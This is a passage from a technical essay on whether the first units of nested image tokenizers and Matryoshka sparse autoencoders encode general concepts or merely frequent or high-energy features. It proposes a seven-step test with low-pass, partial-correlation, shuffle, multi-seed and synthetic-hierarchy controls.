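| | 32 | 0.4% | 0.148 | 0.275 | 6.48 |
| | 256 | 0.4% | 0.080 | 0.132 | 4.01 |
| Powers of two | 4 | 11% | 0.209 | 0.440 | 10.39 |
| | 32 | 11% | 0.159 | 0.323 | 8.09 |
| | 256 | 11% | 0.088 | 0.175 | 7.22 |
| Rounded up | 4 | 0.8% | 0.225 | 0.578 | 30.17 |
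| | 32 | 6% | 0.149 | 0.278 | 6.78 |
| | 256 | 50% | 0.079 | 0.125 | 3.52 |

Training short prefixes more often makes them better but the full code worse. With four tokens, rounding up gives a lower pixel error than the uniform schedule but a worse DreamSim score, so pixel accuracy and perceived similarity can move in opposite directions. The first four tokens may therefore hold somewhat different content under the two schedules, although the loss has the same form. This evidence isn't strong, because the decoder's sampling settings can also shift the balance between pixel accuracy and perceived similarity.

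The final FlexTok models use powers of two, so tokens 129 to 256 form a single block. FlexTok's causal mask lets each token draw only on the image and the tokens before it. The mask orders the tokens within a block, but doesn't require the most important ones to come first.

Schenkel and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison. They trained four nested tokenizers with the same backbone, the same uniform schedule and the same method of quantization, in which each tokenizer learns its own list of 16,384 possible token values. Two use patch-derived tokens, each of which starts as one of the 256 square patches of the image. The other two use register tokens, which start as learned vectors with no place in the image and collect information from all the patches. For each type, they trained one tokenizer with alignment and one without. These are the results for short prefixes and full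 codes:

| Tokens | Alignment | Pixel error, 4 tokens | rFID, 4 tokens | Pixel error, 256 tokens | rFID, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-derived | No | 0.180 | 238.72 | 0.073 | 1.29 |
| | Yes | 0.205 | 73.89 | 0.077 | 1.21 |
| Register | No | 0.185 | 223.42 | 0.074 | 1.29 |
| | Yes | 0.208 | 212.21 | 0.085 | 1.67 |

For patch-derived tokens, adding alignment made four-token reconstructions 14% less accurate at the pixel level but much more realistic. It changed both measures only slightly at full length, so it mostly affected what the first units contributed. Wen and colleagues similarly found that alignment in Semanticist made little difference to the full code but significantly increased the contribution of the first few tokens.

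These two experiments support the view that the loss determines the order in which a nested code stores information, because each changed one loss term and found a different result in the first units. But neither measured object categories or spatial frequencies at each prefix length, so they don't show whether the early content shifted from low spatial frequencies to object categories.

Schenkel and colleagues did measure how widely each token affects the image. They replaced token $i$ with a random one, calculated the share $q_{i,j}$ of the resulting change that fell in patch $j$, and computed the spatial entropy

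$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{256} q_{i,j} \log q_{i,j}$$

Entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is 0 for a token that changes a single patch and 5.55 for one that changes all 256 patches equally. In patch-derived codes, entropy generally fell from the first tokens to the last, so early tokens affected wider areas. Alignment weakened this trend. In register codes, entropy stayed fairly high even for late tokens, and alignment raised it further.

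What comes first therefore depends on more than the loss. With the same loss and schedule, forming the tokens differently changed how their influence varied with rank. In *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that when they aligned the tokens themselves with a vision model's patch features, the tokens fell into the order of the patches, row by row. Aligning the encoder's internal patch features instead avoided this. In a row-by-row code, the first token would describe the top left corner, which is neither a general concept nor a low frequency.

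High entropy shouldn't count as evidence for either reading, because a token for overall brightness and a token for "dog" could both change most of the image. Some of the highest scores even belong to tokens that barely change the image, since the score measures how evenly a change is spread, not how large it is.

### A low-pass control

To find out whether a prefix holds more than a blur, a researcher can compare its reconstruction with a blurred copy of the original that has the same spectrum. A filter that weakens high frequencies and keeps low ones is called a low-pass filter. For each image and prefix length, the researcher measures the power $P_{\text{orig}}(f)$ of the original and $P_{\text{rec}}(f)$ of the reconstruction, then multiplies the original's waves at frequency $f$ by

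$$g(f) = \sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{rec}}(f)}{P_{\text{orig}}(f)}}$$

If the reconstruction has 81% of the original's power at 4 cycles and 1% at 32 cycles, the filter multiplies the original's waves at those frequencies by 0.9 and 0.1. The same classifier then labels the reconstruction and the filtered original. If it does no better on the reconstruction, a blurred layout is enough to explain the category information in the prefix. If it does clearly better, the prefix probably contains information about the object that the blurred image lacks.

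The filtered image is a demanding control because it keeps the original's phases, so its layout is right even where the reconstruction's is wrong. But classifiers usually learn from sharp photographs and may fail on blurred ones that contain enough information to identify the object. Training the classifier on both sharp and blurred images would make the comparison fairer.

The classification test by Miwa and colleagues is a rough version of this control. They ran the same classifier on One-D-Piece reconstructions and on images compressed with JPEG and WebP, which save space largely by discarding fine detail.

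| Image | Approximate size in bytes | Correct class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-D-Piece, 16 tokens | 24 | 50.4 |
| One-D-Piece, 32 tokens | 48 | 62.3 |
| One-D-Piece, 64 tokens | 96 | 73.1 |
| JPEG, lowest quality | 2,063 | 28.4 |
| WebP, lowest quality | 1,964 | 66.4 |
| Original photograph | | 84.1 |

Sixteen tokens easily beat JPEG but lose to WebP, so the answer depends on which format is used in place of a blurred image. Heavy JPEG compression also leaves visible square edges, which may confuse the classifier more than a smooth blur would. Miwa and colleagues designed the test to compare compression methods and didn't match the images' frequency spectra.

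Matching the power isn't enough for Semanticist and FlexTok, because their decoders produce sharp images from any prefix. $g(f)$ would be close to 1, and the filtered image would be almost the original photograph. Multiplying the original's waves by the agreement score $c(f)$ instead, with negative values set to zero, would keep mainly the frequencies that the reconstruction reproduces accurately. The reconstruction would still have invented sharp detail that the control lacks. A generative model could add detail to the control too, but it would need to be trained on blurred images without access to the tokens or the class.

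The researcher should score both images on broad and narrow labels, because blur alone preserves broad categories better than narrow ones. Suppose a prefix gets 80% of broad categories and 40% of breeds right. If the filtered image scores 79% and 39%, the prefix's higher score on broad categories comes from the blur. If it scores 55% and 38%, the prefix adds information mainly about broad categories, as expected if the first units encode general concepts. If it scores 78% and 15%, the prefix adds information mainly about breeds, which is evidence against that hypothesis even though the prefix scores higher on broad categories.

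## Designing a test that separates generality from its rivals

Some researchers already rely on the generality claim. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) treats the first 128 latents of a nested dictionary for Gemma-2-2B as the most general, and reports that they predict the brain's responses to sentences better than the other 30,000-plus latents combined. If those 128 are only the most frequent latents, the brain may be tracking frequent features rather than general ones.

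The low-pass control deals with this kind of question for image codes. For a Matryoshka SAE, a researcher can use the seven steps below. They require the dictionary, the language model it was trained on, a large sample of text and a taxonomy such as WordNet.

### Step 1: label the latents without seeing their rank

The researcher first writes down how to score generality and which latents to exclude. The score can't depend on word counts from a corpus, which rules out Resnik's corpus-based information content but allows taxonomy depth or intrinsic information content.

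The next choice is which latents to label. In Chanin's public dictionaries, the last of the five blocks holds three quarters of the latents, so two latents picked at random share a block 60% of the time. These ties limit how high a rank correlation can go. If $p_b$ is the share of the sample in block $b$, a dictionary whose blocks follow generality perfectly reaches only

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_b p_b^3}$$

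which is 0.76 for a random sample. Taking 100 latents from each block raises the limit to 0.98.

A colleague then replaces each latent's index with a random number and gives the labeller the same number of passages for every latent. The passages should cover the whole range of activation strengths, because the strongest examples of a latent affected by hedging may all show one child concept. The labeller picks a node in the taxonomy or marks the latent as fitting none, and a program looks up the score.

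Hiding the index doesn't remove every clue to a latent's rank. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied which latents reappear when training starts from a different random seed. GPT-5 could tell the reappearing latents from the others with 88% accuracy from their written explanations alone. The reappearing latents also fire more often, so the wording of a label can hint at a latent's frequency and therefore at its rank. This is a good reason to have the labeller judge only the node.

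The labels are unreliable if two labellers often choose nodes at different levels. If most latents in the first block don't fit anywhere in the taxonomy, the researcher can still run the remaining steps, but the results will describe only the few latents that do fit. For every block, the researcher should report the share of latents that don't fit.

Automated labels save time but add errors that depend on how often a latent fires. Usually one language model writes an explanation from passages that activate the latent strongly, and another uses it to predict where the latent fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a random sample of text may never activate a rare latent, which leaves the explanation untested. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders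 Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, avoided this by testing each explanation on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that didn't. Even so, the average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Automated labels may be less reliable for frequent latents. Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the latents supplying the largest share of total activation were harder to interpret and more redundant. Many of these are probably in the first block of a nested dictionary, so label errors may be most common in the block that is supposed to encode the most general concepts. Checking 20 automated labels by hand in each block would show whether they are.

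### Step 2: record frequency and energy

For each latent, the researcher records its block, its firing frequency $f$ on text not used in training, its mean squared activation when it fires, and the length of its decoder direction $d$. The length matters because doubling a latent's activations and halving its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The energy is

$$E = f \cdot \overline{a^2} \cdot \lVert d \rVert^2$$

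where $\overline{a^2}$ is the mean squared activation. A latent that fires on 2% of tokens with a mean squared activation of 9 and a direction of length 0.5 has an energy of 0.045. As a check, deleting the latent should raise the squared reconstruction error by about this amount. If it doesn't, the measured rise is the better number to use.

These values describe latents, and an early rank can raise a latent's firing rate. Holding the firing rate fixed would then remove part of the variation in rank that the test is meant to explain. The researcher therefore also needs to measure how often each concept occurs in the text, counting "dog" and "cat" as mentions of "mammal". Multiplying that frequency by the squared distance between the model's average activation with the concept and without it gives a rough energy that doesn't depend on the dictionary. The main analysis should use the concept's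 frequency and energy, with the latent-level values as a check.

### Step 3: compare matched concepts from different branches

In the small taxonomy used earlier, "reptile" and "spaniel" are equally frequent, but "reptile" is closer to the root. If "reptile" is in an earlier block than "spaniel", frequency can't explain why.

The researcher collects as many such pairs as possible, with frequencies within about 10% of each other, and excludes pairs whose two concepts fall in the same block. If generality plays no part, the broader concept should come first in about half of the remaining pairs. Suppose it comes first in 70 of 100. Broad concepts might activate more strongly, so the researcher repeats the count with pairs that also match on energy. A drop to about 50 of 100 would mean that energy explained the first result, while a count still near 70 would support generality.

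*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) shows how much concept size can distort a comparison like this. It tests whether an SAE keeps a narrower concept under a broader one that includes it, using pairs of concepts, most of them defined by spelling. The share of pairs that were not nested rose from 12% to 63% as the narrower concept got smaller and more latents were active. The direction of the narrower concept seemed to predict moderately well whether a pair was nested, scoring 0.29, where 0.5 means no separation. Controlling for size moved the score to 0.38, so size accounted for about two fifths of the apparent effect.

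Each concept should appear in only one matched pair. Otherwise, one unusual concept can skew the result without being noticed. For example, a single misplaced "reptile" latent could decide 40 comparisons that look independent.

### Step 4: calculate the partial rank correlation

Matching discards most of the concepts. A partial rank correlation uses all of them, by removing from both rank and generality whatever a straight-line relation with frequency can predict, and then correlating what is left:

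$$r_{RG \cdot F} = \frac{r_{RG} - r_{RF}\, r_{GF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RF}^2)(1 - r_{GF}^2)}}$$

Here $G$ is generality, $F$ is frequency, and $R$ is rank, scored so that earlier blocks have higher values. All three correlations are Spearman, which compare orderings instead of raw values.

Take an invented case in which rank correlates at 0.60 with generality and at 0.80 with frequency, and generality correlates at 0.70 with frequency. The 0.60 looks like good evidence for the generality reading, but frequency alone would produce $0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.56$ of it:

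$$r_{RG \cdot F} = \frac{0.60 - 0.56}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.51}} = \frac{0.04}{0.43} \approx 0.09$$

With generality held fixed, the correlation between rank and frequency is 0.67, so frequency predicts rank well even among equally general concepts. With frequency held fixed, the correlation between rank and generality is only 0.09, so generality adds almost no predictive value. With 300 concepts, the 95% interval for that second correlation is roughly −0.02 to 0.20, and it would be wider if concepts from the same branch tend to share a block.

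Measuring frequency from a small text sample can reverse this conclusion. If noise in the counts lowers both correlations with frequency by 10%, to 0.72 and 0.63, the partial correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.27, because the formula removes too little of frequency's effect. Random errors in the generality labels have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Lowering both correlations with generality by 10% reduces the partial correlation from 0.09 to 0.08. A modest positive result is therefore believable only if it stays the same with a larger text sample.

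The formula also misses curved relations between the rankings, but a shuffle test can handle these. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of how language models reason, used a similar control. Success in that study depended heavily on a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main classifiers still did better on the real labels. To test generality, the researcher would sort concepts into narrow frequency bins, then shuffle the generality scores within each bin and recalculate the plain correlation, repeating these last two steps a thousand times. If the real correlation is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, frequency is enough to explain it.

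The researcher then repeats the calculation with energy in place of frequency, and with both held fixed.

Controlling for frequency can also remove too much, because broad coverage is part of what makes a concept frequent. It leaves a comparison between broad concepts that are rare for their breadth and narrow ones that are common for theirs, which may be an unusual set. A partial correlation near zero doesn't make the first units any less general. In the invented case the plain correlation is still 0.60, so someone who only wants to find general concepts would do well to look in the first blocks. The near-zero partial correlation means that ranking concepts by frequency would also have found them, and the researcher should report both correlations.

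### Step 5: run the controls

Shuffling the block labels among all the latents, as *Peeling the Matryoshka* did with embedding dimensions, shows what the correlation would be with no order. This test is easy to pass, because an order based purely on frequency would pass it too.

An ordinary SAE provides a stricter comparison. The researcher trains one with the same size, data and sparsity as the nested SAE, sorts its latents by energy, and divides them into blocks of the same sizes. If its first blocks hold concepts that are just as general, nesting has only sorted the latents by energy. Nesting can also give broad concepts intact latents by reducing absorption, so the researcher should compare only concepts for which both dictionaries have a good latent. Otherwise the nested dictionary could score higher just because it has good latents for more broad concepts.

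Researchers may instead test a whole block at once by training a probe on its latents to predict broad categories. But a probe can succeed by memorising words, and it can memorise far more of them with a block of 24,576 latents than with a block of 128. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving every word a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control.

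| Probe on ELMo, a language model | Real parts of speech (%) | Random ones (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer looks slightly better on accuracy but clearly worse on selectivity, and the ranking of an early block and a late one could reverse in the same way. Hewitt and Liang also found that shrinking the probe's hidden layer to ten units reliably helped, while dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't.

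*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels. The paper explains that the representation itself may contain what the control task needs, since anything that identifies a word also identifies its random label. A first block with a latent for "the" would have this advantage on the control task. Testing the probe on words absent from its training set avoids the problem, because memorised labels then predict no better than chance.

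### Several seeds

The result also has to hold after retraining, and many individual latents don't reappear. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of ordinary SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared in dictionaries of about 32,000 for Pythia-160M, a small model, and 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

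It therefore makes more sense to follow concepts across runs. In each run, the researcher finds the latent that best detects "reptile" and records which block it is in. Agreement between runs has to be compared with chance. Latents drawn at random from Chanin's block sizes would agree 60% of the time, so 70% agreement would be only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Keeping only the latents that reappear across seeds would bias the test. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared latents found in at least 95% of the runs with latents found in at most 5%. The stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens and the unstable ones on 0.18%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Filtering for stability would therefore remove many rare latents that respond to spelling, and could change the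 relation between frequency and generality. The SAEs being compared also need equal training, since *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that the overlap between SAEs from two seeds grows as training continues.

Those experiments used dictionaries without an order. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) measured whether rank is reproducible by matching latents between seeds and calculating the rank correlation between their positions. For a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was close to 0 within the first 128 latents, which form a single block, and around 0.5 over longer prefixes. The argument about blocks predicts this pattern. The paper's ordered SAE, which has a prefix ending at every latent, reached almost 0.8.

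Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem that the ordered loss recovers features from most to least frequent, which would support the frequency reading. But the proof assumes that the solution follows the frequency order and doesn't show that this order gives a lower loss. Under the energy rule, the loss may instead favour a rarer feature that activates more strongly, as in Chanin's counterexample. The toy data used to test the theorem draw every feature's strength from the same distribution, so frequency and energy give the same order. All the readings require a reproducible rank, so finding one doesn't favour any of them.

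*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a different kind of stability. In each of seven training cycles, Martin-Linares and Ling kept the early latents that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's next-token predictions, froze their encoder directions, and retrained everything else. They ended with 197 latents that had survived the last two cycles. Few latents carried over at 20 to 80 active latents per token, but many did at 160 and 320. The frozen latents started each cycle at the front, so their survival isn't evidence that training would put them there again. The paper also notes that freezing a latent's direction doesn't fix its threshold or firing rate, so the researcher has to repeat step 2 for every run.

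### Step 6: plant a hierarchy with known energies

Researchers can't choose how strongly a model represents "animal" in real text, but they can easily control the strength of a feature in synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* provides tools for doing this. Its standard data set has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees where a feature can occur only when its parent does. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end processor, so training with 20 seeds would take less than a day.

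The standard settings can't separate the readings. A parent is more general than its child and at least as frequent. Because average strength also falls from 5.0 for the most frequent features to 4.0 for the rarest, the parent almost always has more energy too. The paper states that nesting favours "more common, general concepts" at low indices, but these data can't show whether commonness or generality is responsible. The software accepts any distribution of probabilities and strengths, so the invented values below are chosen to make each reading predict a different order.

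| Planted feature | Steps from the root | Frequency | Strength | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, root of a rare tree | 0 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.18 |
| B, common leaf of a second tree | 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C, strong leaf of a third tree | 3 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.36 |
| D, parent of C | 2 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.12 |

Ordering by generality puts A first, then D, with B and C last. Ordering by frequency gives B, D, A, C, and ordering by energy gives C, A, D, B. The most direct comparison is between C and D. C is a specific feature with three times the energy of its parent, so it should come before D if energy sets the order and after D if generality does.

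The researcher should plant many copies of this set, since four features could easily end up in the same block. The researcher should also check the first block for latents that almost never fire, because a parent whose latent has died will look as if training had ranked it late. *SynthSAEBench* reports that nested SAEs are prone to such dead latents when few latents are active, and that a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix reduces their number.

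Nested dictionaries suit such a test because, despite poor reconstruction, they recovered the benchmark's true features best in most settings. Their best average F1 score for detecting a feature was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes, so some latents will be poor detectors even on this benchmark. As with the smaller planted trees, these scores do not account for a latent's position in the dictionary.

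Synthetic data can show what the loss and the training process do with features of known strength, but not whether a language model gives general concepts more energy than specific ones, or whether it stores every concept as a single direction, as the benchmark assumes. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows what number of features or amount of hierarchy would be realistic. If C comes before D, then energy can override generality, but only the measurements from step 2 can show whether it often does so in Gemma.

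### Step 7: remove the latent

A label such as "animal" may be broader than the latent it describes. To check, the researcher subtracts the latent's contribution from the model's activations and measures how much worse a probe then detects each kind of animal, such as dogs, cats, snakes and fish. The researcher should average the results over kinds rather than tokens. If dogs make up 80% of the animal mentions and the latent works only for dogs, averaging over tokens gives 80% coverage, while averaging over ten kinds gives 10%.

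An effect that is missing for some kinds suggests absorption, and one concentrated on a single kind suggests hedging. An effect that is only weaker for some kinds may be the soft absorption that Grandien and colleagues found in nested dictionaries, so the test should measure the effect's size as well as its presence. In each case, the experimenter should give the latent a narrower label and repeat step 4.

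According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". A probe trained before the removal may fail even though the information is still present in another form. Training a new probe afterwards shows whether the model can still represent "animal" without the latent. If it can, the latent contributes to the concept but isn't the only part of the model that encodes it, which is enough for this test.

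Comparing the effects of early and late latents requires another correction for frequency. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their lower activity, and removing the stable ones still had a far larger effect. Given the firing rates in Bussmann and colleagues' dictionary, a fair comparison between its first and last blocks would remove about 60 late latents for each early one.

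### Reading the results

| Outcome | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| Rank and generality correlate no better than in shuffled order | None: the blocks are not in order of generality |
| Most of the first block has no place in the taxonomy | Frequency or energy, depending on which predicts rank better |
| The plain correlation is high, but it disappears with concept frequency held fixed | Frequency, with general concepts early because they are common |
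| Broader concepts come first in pairs matched on frequency, but not in pairs also matched on energy | Energy |
| An ordinary SAE sorted by energy has equally general first blocks | Energy, with nesting acting as a sort |
| The planted child with high energy comes before its parent | Energy, at least for the loss and training method used |
| The planted root of a rare tree comes before both leaves, including the one with more energy | Generality |
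| The partial correlation stays clearly positive with frequency and energy both fixed, in every seed, and removing early latents affects the whole range of their concepts | Generality |
| The sign of the partial correlation changes between seeds | None, until more runs or better labels settle it |
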